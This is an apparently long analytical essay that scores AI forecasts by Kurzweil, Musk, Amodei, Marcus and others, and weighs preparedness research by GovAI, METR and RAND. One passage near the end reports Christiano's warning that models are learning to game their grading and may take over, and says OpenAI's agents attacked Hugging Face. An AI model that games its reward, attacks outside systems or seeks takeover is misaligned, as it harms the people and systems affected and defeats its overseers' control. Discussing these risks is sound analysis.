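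Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite, for example, a sepsis-prediction tool sold to American hospitals, which missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. They also doubt that intelligence alone gives a system much power. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access, and they expect more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

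They recommend policies that build resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put more effort into email filters and bank account security than into making the model refuse. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few systems that could fail. RAND has since added the economic argument that a country that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could overtake one that rushed.

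Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project that AI was already spreading much faster than earlier technologies, partly because doctors, programmers and other professionals use it without waiting for their institutions. He also argued that past technologies are a poor guide to one that can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this kind of argument by saying that better AI methods don't remove the delays outside the laboratory, where organisations need experience with a system before they trust it with more responsibility.

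The evidence since then supports each side on different points. Research reported by GovAI found that language models alone could affect an average of 17% of tasks in American companies, and 47% once other software partly incorporated them. Much of the effect therefore depends on the slow work of building the models into other software, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But in a randomised trial of legal work, AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks tested, so some users may benefit before their firms reorganise.

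METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before fits less well with the normal-technology view, since a company can speed up its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions, which casts doubt on that prediction. Their claims about slow adoption have held up better than their claims about the limits of AI's abilities.

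In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project about what they agreed on. They agreed that AI able to do nearly all human work would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a few years. They also agreed that AI companies should be more transparent and that AI should not control critical systems for now. Their remaining dispute is largely about how fast the biggest changes will come. Resilience takes years to build, so it would help less if those changes came in two years than if they took thirty.

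The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests how governments could act despite this dispute. Coordination was useful in most scenarios, and both sides could support it. Ways of containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure stood out as needed only in the very worst scenarios, and these are close to the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. But shutting off deployed systems was decisive in about nine scenarios, and the team classed only seven as existential, so at least some milder or unclassified crises seem to need it too.

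### How GovAI's work reaches decisions

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) shows how research of this kind can reach governments and companies. It has lent staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD. In 2025 its research team grew from 11 to 17 people and its full-time staff from about 30 to 40, while its spending almost doubled to $11.9 million. It listed 28 papers and reports that year, many written with outsiders, on subjects from biological attacks to the cost of data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

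Training may have more influence than the papers. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 fellows for three months each (its director's introduction gives the number as 74). About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, but GovAI chose them from a very large pool, and many might have found such jobs anyway. GovAI could better judge the fellowship's effect by also tracking the applicants it nearly accepted.

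GovAI's clearest connection to a policy is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was one of the vice-chairs who drafted the parts on the most capable models. His role shows that GovAI had influence over the text, but it is unclear how much, because about a thousand people commented on the drafts and GovAI's report doesn't identify a clause that would have been different without him.

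Companies don't always follow GovAI's advice. In 2025 its researchers raised concerns about safety policies that let a company lower its protections in response to competitors' releases. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep adequate safeguards regardless of what its competitors did.

### Judging plans for events that have not happened

Another GovAI report shows why it is hard to prove that such work is worth the money. Luca Righetti estimated what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 / 0.0085). Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work reached similar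 central estimates, but all were very uncertain.

If a government paid for protections that removed the whole increase, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 98.5% (0.9985¹⁰), compared with 90.4% (0.99¹⁰) without them. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be almost no evidence that the protections had worked, even though they would have saved 120,000 lives on average. Critics could still call the money wasted, and supporters could still call it a success.

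Planners can get better evidence from smaller tests. RAND could run its exercise with groups that have a written response plan and groups that don't, then compare how long each takes to identify the attacker and choose a response. Britain already tests its 23 national response capabilities, and in 2026 a team looked for weaknesses in the assessment for the first time. The next assessment could include AI crises, but no department is responsible for working out which capabilities they would require.

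Some preparations also have benefits that officials can measure straight away. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, a central monitoring service has helped the British government cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses in its systems from 50 days to eight. Faster fixes make attacks harder for criminals, foreign states and AI agents alike.

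## Ray Kurzweil's predictions and how they were scored

Plans for events that haven't happened are hard to judge, but dated predictions can be scored once their dates pass. Ray Kurzweil has made hundreds of them. Before he became famous as a futurist, he invented a reading machine for blind people and commercial speech-recognition systems. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil counted 86% of the predictions for 2009 as correct or nearly so, while two groups of volunteers put the figure at 42% and 30%.

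### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his method the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

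The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its limits. Kurzweil expects growth to continue from one technology to the next because engineers have more reason to look for a replacement as the old technology nears its limits, and they can use the best existing computers to design the new one. He thought engineers would be unable to shrink transistors further by 2019 and would then build circuits in three dimensions.

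He also wrote a simple model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that

*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

so that d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which makes the growth exponential. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, as it did on his graph.

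The second equation is the doubtful one, because it assumes that computers twice as powerful produce new knowledge twice as fast. That assumption fails if the easiest discoveries come first. If the rate of new knowledge were instead proportional to the square root of computing power, *W* would grow with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth in the long run.

### How he gets to 2029 and 2045

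Kurzweil fitted this curve to his data, where *S* is the number of calculations per second for $1,000:

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Kurzweil estimated that $1,000 would buy about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000 and 10¹⁶ in 2023. He estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶. On these figures, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023. The *Singularity is Near Appendix*, from his 2005 book, halves the estimate for the brain but keeps the date. It also predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of all human brains around 2049.

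Kurzweil argued that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift the date by only a few years. On his curve, a hundredfold error shifts it by about six years. If computing power per dollar instead doubled steadily every two years, the same error would shift it by 13. Kurzweil's curve, like the disputed one behind AI 2027, makes the starting point look unimportant because growth keeps speeding up.

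Kurzweil thought human-level AI would need the right software as well as powerful hardware, and that the most promising way to develop the software was to scan a human brain in detail and copy its design. He expected brain scanners to improve exponentially too, and robots the size of blood cells to be able to scan a brain from inside by 2030. He based his prediction of human-level AI by 2029 on these expectations. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that an AI will then "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls this the Singularity, a change so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history.

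On Kurzweil's curve, computing becomes about 220 million times cheaper between 2023 and 2045. That is nearly 28 doublings, and a billionfold increase takes about 30, so 2045 is roughly consistent with his hardware forecast. But a billion times the computing power need not mean a billion times the intelligence.

### What is data and what is analogy

Kurzweil's figures for computing power per dollar are real measurements, as are his similar figures for computer memory, DNA sequencing and the number of computers on the internet. They support a forecast that computing will keep getting cheaper quickly, though not necessarily at an ever faster rate. The first test suggests that his curve was too steep. In late 2022 Nvidia's best consumer graphics card cost about $1,600 and could do roughly 10¹⁵ simple calculations per second, so $1,000 bought less than a tenth of a brain's computing power by his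 2001 estimate. The delay will probably be years rather than decades.

Kurzweil's wider law of accelerating returns rests mostly on analogy. He applies it to all of evolution, from the first cells through the appearance of humans to the World Wide Web, because the gaps between these milestones keep shrinking. But he chose the milestones, and people remember many more events from the recent past than from the distant past. An asteroid could also have delayed the evolution of intelligent life by millions of years, which would be surprising if the pace of evolution followed a law.

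His statements about "progress" have a similar weakness. He assumes that its rate doubles every decade, so that people will make a century's worth, at the pace of 2000, in 25 years:

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100

The sum is right, but nobody has a unit for progress in general, so nobody can check whether its rate has doubled.

### How Kurzweil scored himself

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 and that 102 were right, 89 of them "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He judged 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The correct and essentially correct predictions together make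 up 86% of the total, and the correct ones alone make up 78%.

Kurzweil's report explains each verdict, which shows how generous some of them are. He had predicted that the average household would have more than 100 computers, including the chips inside appliances. The research firm he cites estimated about 30 per home, and he adds about three dozen for a car. He says the total, roughly 66, approximates 100, and he scores the prediction as essentially correct. He also says three-dimensional chips were already in common use, but cites a forecast that one main type would have 6% of the market by 2015.

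John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that loose wording made many of the predictions almost impossible to disprove. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010 because they would be so small that people would wear them. Rennie pointed out that if smartphones count as fulfilling this prediction, it had already come true when Kurzweil made it.

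Others repeated the 86% without saying whose figure it was. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions*, which scored Kurzweil at 7%, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calling 86% a "stunning" accuracy rate for the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's". The 147 were only the predictions for 2009 from a single book, and Kurzweil had graded them himself. Diamandis wasn't neutral either, since he and Kurzweil had founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on technologies that improve exponentially.

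### Two predictions, several verdicts

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "cables are disappearing", and that mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would connect by short-range wireless. He scored this as correct because he hadn't said that cables would be gone. The researcher Stuart Armstrong still had cables around his desk, but he accepted that wireless devices had spread and called the prediction weakly true. Some readers of Armstrong's assessment called it false because most of the listed devices were still usually wired. Kurzweil, Armstrong and these readers mostly agreed about the facts, but under Kurzweil's reading, a modest rise in sales of wireless mice would have been nearly enough to make the prediction true.

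In the second example, the scores depended more on the prediction's details than on its wording. Kurzweil expected computers that understood speech to be everywhere by 2009 and to handle simple purchases and bookings. They would often have animated characters, so making a reservation would feel like a video call with a simulated person. He scored this as partially correct and admitted that such systems weren't yet everywhere. Armstrong called it weakly true because, apart from the animated face, it closely described Siri, the iPhone assistant that came out in 2010. Stricter readers called it false because the face was part of the prediction and few people used such assistants for routine business.

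Someone who gives credit for each correct detail will score predictions with several details much higher than someone who requires every detail to be right. If a prediction has five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the first method gives an average score of 80%, while the second counts the prediction as correct only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Scores also depend on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that cars would drive themselves over long distances on "intelligent roads", while most local roads would still be ordinary. He counted this as one prediction and marked it wrong, judging it about ten years too early. Armstrong's list split it in two. One volunteer marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true, so the prediction Kurzweil himself marked wrong scored 50%.

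### The outside scores

Armstrong began with ten randomly chosen predictions for 2009. He judged five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. The sample was small, but if Kurzweil's true success rate had been 86%, ten random predictions would include six or fewer successes less than 4% of the time.

Armstrong then asked for volunteers on Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit forum about the future. According to the companion post *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split the book's predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a different random order. Eighteen people signed up and nine took part, making 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They counted a prediction as true if it came true by the end of 2011, which allowed for some of the delays that Kurzweil had excused.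 Armstrong (2013) reported the results along with those of a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia.

| Scorer | Year predicted | Right or mostly right | Partly right, or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
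| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil couldn't claim to be right more than half the time. Both groups found more than a tenth of the statements impossible to judge true or false, which supports Rennie's complaint about vague wording.

The volunteers' figures are rough too. They knew whose predictions they were judging, and some may not have known about products that already existed. Youtopia's figure is the less reliable of the two because its volunteers didn't work in random order. A better test would hide the author's name and give some raters the opposite of each prediction, because people tend to agree with any statement that sounds plausible. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 42% and 86%.

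### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong organised a second assessment, of 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told volunteers to judge only whether each statement was true, however obvious or specific it was, and to ignore the effects of Covid-19. Ignoring Covid-19 made a difference to at least two predictions, that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote, because the pandemic briefly made both come true.

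Thirty-four volunteers, including Zvi Mowshowitz and Daniel Kokotajlo, sent in 3,078 judgements, and 24 of them scored all 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the judgements were "true", 12% were "weakly true" and 52% were "false". The volunteers agreed moderately well, so differences in strictness can't explain the low score.

The assessors unanimously called five statements false, all about virtual reality or artificial touch. One was that phone calls would have three-dimensional images so lifelike that a caller would seem to be in the room. The five statements depend on the same few technologies, so they amount to one or two mistakes counted five times. The best-scoring statement was that poverty would still be a problem, which took no knowledge of technology to predict. The next best was the more impressive prediction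 that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases recorded almost everything they did.

Kurzweil's supporters sometimes say that he is right but about ten years early. If so, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029, and volunteers could check this by scoring the same list again. A reader who reviewed them in 2020 thought the software predictions had done much better than those about hardware and biology. Computer chips were still made of silicon, although Kurzweil had expected carbon nanotubes. But speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough in the previous few years, and neural networks were widely used, as he had expected.

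### The case for Kurzweil

A score of 42% is more impressive for Kurzweil's predictions than it would be for yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets half right, because his descriptions of the future could go wrong in many ways. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself. This verdict on the 2009 predictions is fair, though nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. One reader remembered marking in the book's margins, as a high-school student, which predictions seemed likely, and a few hundred copies marked this way would have given a useful comparison.

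Some of Kurzweil's successful predictions were also less original than they look. In 1990 he predicted portable computers connected to international networks of libraries and databases. Such networks did spread around the world, and the number of people with internet access grew from about 2 million in 1990 to 124 million by 2000. But IEEE Spectrum notes that by 1987 the French were already using nearly three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

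Kurzweil also objects that his critics treat small errors in timing as complete failures. He had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one to start work in 2012. He says critics usually claim that such things are decades or centuries away, or impossible. This defence works well for long-range predictions, where three years hardly matter, but less well for a ten-year prediction, especially since Kurzweil says he began forecasting because inventions fail when their timing is wrong.

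### How 2029 looks in late 2026

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by that year, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. The money will go to a charity the winner chooses. In 2010 neuroscientists and AI researchers still called his timetable highly unrealistic, because nobody had more than a faint idea of how to build such a machine. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both the 2029 date and his prediction of 2045 for the singularity.

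Kurzweil's date now falls within the range of professional forecasts, between the AI Futures Project's estimates of November 2026 and the much later dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. He could easily be wrong by several years, but experts can no longer dismiss the date as absurd.

How likely Kurzweil is to be right depends on the version of his prediction. AI looks likely to pass the Turing test by 2029, although the bet has elaborate rules for the test. Doing everything that any human can do is a much higher standard, because it includes physical work, which both professional forecasts leave out, and means matching even the best surgeon and the best plumber.

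Companies developed today's AI by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, whereas Kurzweil mainly expected AI to come from scanning a brain and copying it. They did the training in data centres that cost vastly more than $1,000. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ calculations, a number that would take one brain about 160 years by his 2001 estimate. But Kurzweil had described something like training on text as another possibility. He wrote in 2001 that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. Language models trained on a large part of the internet appeared at the end of that decade.

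Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 is much less well supported. It requires people to merge their brains with machines, so it depends on hardware and biology, the areas where his predictions for 2019 were least accurate.

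## Popular AI commentary by executives, podcasters and critics

Kurzweil put his predictions in books, where volunteers could find and score them. Most people now hear about AI's future from company heads, podcasters, newsletter writers and professional sceptics, who scatter their predictions across posts and interviews and rarely check them later. Commentators also pass on other people's research and can leave out much of it, as with METR's chart of time horizons.

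### What happened to METR's chart

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports the result with its caveats. The 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR gave no exact figure.

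Outsiders had tried to predict METR's result for Claude Mythos a month earlier. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) compared the test scores and time horizons of 14 reasoning models and estimated a time horizon of 16 hours. Another extrapolation, from a different index, gave 87 hours, well outside METR's interval. Both were more careful than most of the commentary that followed the result. Alarmed posts spread on social media, and one person jokingly extended the trend to 580 times the age of the universe.

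News outlets and newsletters had been simplifying the chart for months:

- Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers in February that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. But it is the length of the tasks that doubles. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling the horizon would raise the success rate on a given task from 50% to only about 60%.
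- Natural20, a newsletter, reported Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 14.5 hours and stressed that the confidence interval reached 98 hours. METR's correction in March cut these figures to 12 and 66. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate to 8 or 20 hours.
- gentic.news (2026) reported that Mythos had reached the superforecasters' end-of-year figure for the 80% horizon in late May. METR had published the result on 8 May.
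- The business professor Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), wrote that an AI could do "17 hours of human work" in April. Mollick mentioned the 50% success rate but not the confidence interval, and added that other studies suggest 17 weeks or more. At METR's latest doubling time, 17 hours in April would become about 54 hours six months later, whereas 17 working weeks is 680 hours. The longer figure may be right for tasks that are easy to check, where models do much better.

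The journalist Derek Thompson's rule is that a measure loses precision as it becomes a popular meme. METR may be partly to blame in this case. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that METR's blog and tweets had left out qualifications that were in its paper.

### Which corrections were right

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is probably the best-known critic of today's AI methods. A couple of days after the Mythos result, he objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart measures a 50% success rate and covers only software, so it shows neither reliability nor general intelligence.

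Both points are correct. At 80% reliability, Mythos's horizon was only about three hours. Thomas Kwa of METR had already written in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model has to operate a computer by sight. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Marcus was less fair to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Marcus called this a red herring because models still failed many of the tasks at 80% or 95% reliability. But Wildeford was worried that the test could no longer measure the best models' limits, a problem METR had just acknowledged at the 50% level. A 99% horizon would be even harder to measure. According to Kwa, it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and if 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's 99% horizon could come out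 as zero. The lack of a 99% curve is therefore not evidence about how reliable the models are.

Marcus also likened extrapolating the trend to expecting a baby to keep doubling in weight until college. Growth has to slow eventually, but the comparison doesn't help predict when. Six months later, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of 3.6 months.

MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI" in February. In a November follow-up, as summarised by Newsroom America, the magazine asked how far progress on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to work that is harder to judge. This is a better question than whether a 50% success rate is a high enough threshold, since success rates on a fixed set of tasks tend to rise with each new model. Models have also made some progress on harder-to-judge work. A year ago METR rated models "clearly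 below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's summary wrongly gives the original chart's doubling time as four months instead of seven.

Corrections can also go out of date. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that METR's study didn't show human-level AI arriving within five years, and that it counted against the most aggressive forecasts. At the time, METR's long-run trend implied a one-month horizon (167 working hours) by 2030. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, or about a year at the latest rate. That would bring the date forward to mid-2027.

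### Elon Musk's dates

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes predictions that are short, dated and easy to check:

| When he said it | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | Tesla began a limited service in Austin in June 2025 |
| March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Not by the end of 2025 |
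| May 2024 | AGI "next year" | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Late 2025 | AGI perhaps as soon as 2026 | Not by early December 2026 |

The March 2024 post is in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous collection of failed predictions. Musk repeated the forecast in an interview that April. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) gave the deadline as the end of 2025, while Quartz quoted Musk as saying "within two years". The prediction would also have failed by the later deadline. The last two rows of the table come from Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

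"Smarter than any single human" is vague because AI's abilities are uneven. Mollick judges AI superhuman at mathematics but still quite bad at long pieces of writing. Models had not overtaken people in every area by the end of 2025, and they still haven't, though someone could cite the mathematics to argue that Musk was only a little early. Musk also said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, which nobody can judge yet.

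His record on cars is similar. By November 2026 Tesla's robotaxis were running without a safety supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and had driven more than 3.3 million miles that way. The technology arrived about five years late, and the cars Tesla sells to the public still need a driver who pays attention.

Being right eventually doesn't make up for years of wrong dates. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening within a year, repeats the forecast annually, and is right only the sixth time. The average Brier score is (5 × 0.64 + 0.04) / 6 = 0.54, more than twice as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Musk rarely gives probabilities, so his score can't be calculated, but anyone who planned a business around his dates would also have been repeatedly wrong.

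### Dario Amodei on who writes the code

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program was for and how to design it.

Across the software industry, AI was not writing close to 90% of code when the first deadline passed in September 2025. In October, Amodei said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Few people who heard the original prediction would have understood it that narrowly. Still, the forecast was better than many programmers thought in 2025, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

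A high share of AI-written code also implies a smaller productivity gain than it seems to. If a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI does 90% of that instantly, the same work takes 64% of the time, so the programmer gets about 1.6 times as much done. Listeners who hear "90%" may expect a tenfold gain, or think that nine in ten programmers will lose their jobs.

Amodei has also predicted that, soon after 2027, AI could be better than nearly everyone at nearly every task. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts this with AI's failure at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The date hasn't arrived, and because Amodei said "could", he won't strictly have been wrong if AI falls short of this by then.

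### Gary Marcus on the limits of deep learning

Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method behind all of today's leading models. GPT-3.5, from the same year, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. Mythos's is 16 hours, about 1,900 times as long, so anyone who took the title as a forecast of stagnation was badly misled.

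Marcus says his 2022 essay was about the limits of pure scaling, meaning bigger networks and more data alone. He credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, and says this vindicates neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He has a case, since the essay did recommend such combinations. But another large part of the progress came from reinforcement learning, which trains the neural network itself. If progress supports Marcus's view whenever a model uses a tool, it is hard to see what could count against it.

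Some of his other claims are much easier to test. In 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that by the end of 2029 AI would not manage at least three of five tasks:

- follow a film and answer questions about it
- do the same for a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

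Musk didn't take Marcus's bet. Marcus looks likely to be wrong about mathematics, because AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs. His prediction about the kitchen seems the safest of the five.

In May 2026 Marcus also guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. The prediction is useful because it has a number and a named test, but it was fairly safe. If earlier models were completing fewer than 5% of such projects, Mythos could have done nearly four times as well without proving him wrong.

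### A manifesto with almost nothing to score

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. It consists mostly of statements that begin "We believe". Andreessen writes that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He also believes that the Earth's population could easily grow to 50 billion, but he doesn't say by when.

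In one of the manifesto's few checkable claims, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to society. This fairly summarises Nordhaus's estimate for the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century, but the estimate doesn't show that AI's benefits will spread the same way. To support the claim about deaths, Andreessen would have to estimate how many people faster AI would save and how many it might kill, and the manifesto gives neither estimate.

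Andreessen's manifesto is a statement of values, so it would be unfair to judge it as a forecast. But Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, describes what he wants to happen and gives very little evidence about what will happen.

### Researchers as commentators

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives at length on his podcast, publicly changed his forecast in 2026. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

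Unlike most commentators, Patel gave both dates and a reason. His reason supports the first date better than the second, because computers can check many results in AI research, as in mathematics, but few in much other expert work. Two weeks later he published a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil argued for a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

Researchers also speak as commentators. Paul Christiano helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center. In November 2026 he told a general audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported his reasoning that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. OpenAI's agents did much the same when they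 attacked Hugging Face.

The evidence for gaming is strong, but the step from there to a takeover within three years needs more argument than a short warning can give. The word "high" also makes the warning hard to score. Without a takeover by November 2029, Christiano's Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.04 if he meant 20% and 0.49 if he meant 70%.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Hinton is an expert on the technology, but his predictions about timing have not always been right. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He later said he had spoken too broadly and got the timing wrong.

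METR's staff also make predictions for the press. In spring 2026 a reporter asked them how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, would start that year. According to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%. These are personal guesses, not results of METR's measurements, though readers could easily give them the same authority as the measurements.

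Popular retellings can also be fairly careful. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez called METR's study of Anthropic perhaps the scariest AI report she had ever seen, but she still gave METR's range of uncertainty and told listeners about the redactions. However, she said METR had ruled out more computing power as the cause, when METR had done so only for training, not for experiments.

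### What commentators stand to gain

Executives have the most obvious incentives. Musk's forecasts help to attract investors, and Amodei's company sells the coding tools whose success he predicted. Warnings can also be good advertising. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests.

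Independent writers need an audience. Natural20 is more likely to gain subscribers by presenting the "scariest chart in AI" than by discussing a wide confidence interval. Mollick published his post on the day his new book came out. Marcus has spent years arguing that deep learning is overrated, so conceding too much would damage his reputation. Safety groups depend on donors who already worry about AI, and an alarming result may help them raise money and recruit staff.

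Claims from people with an incentive to make them need checking, but they can still be true. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were actually 19% slower. The result seemed to contradict METR's famous chart, and sceptics seized on it as proof that AI coding was mostly hype, just as enthusiasts had seized on the chart. METR later estimated that newer tools probably made developers about 20% faster.

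There is little research on the accuracy of AI commentary. The best-known study is *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong, who also organised the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions. It examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and concluded that experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. The researcher Katja Grace later found that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet error, and Sotala and Armstrong agreed. The study couldn't have shown who was more accurate anyway, because most of the dates were still in the future.

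## How the two kinds of work compare in accuracy and technical grounding

In a fair comparison, futurists and people who do preparedness work would answer the same questions, with a deadline for each question and an agreed scoring method. The comparison would also count all of a person's predictions, because people tend to remember the ones that came true. A futurist who gets 20 predictions right out of 500 has a success rate of 4%, but can still fill a speech with those 20. Nobody seems to have run such a comparison, so the evidence comes from studies that meet only some of these conditions.

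### One set of questions for three groups

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament comes closest to a direct comparison, because a sample of educated members of the public answered the same questions as the experts and superforecasters. By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the public did far worse than the other two groups, and a typical member would have ranked near the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

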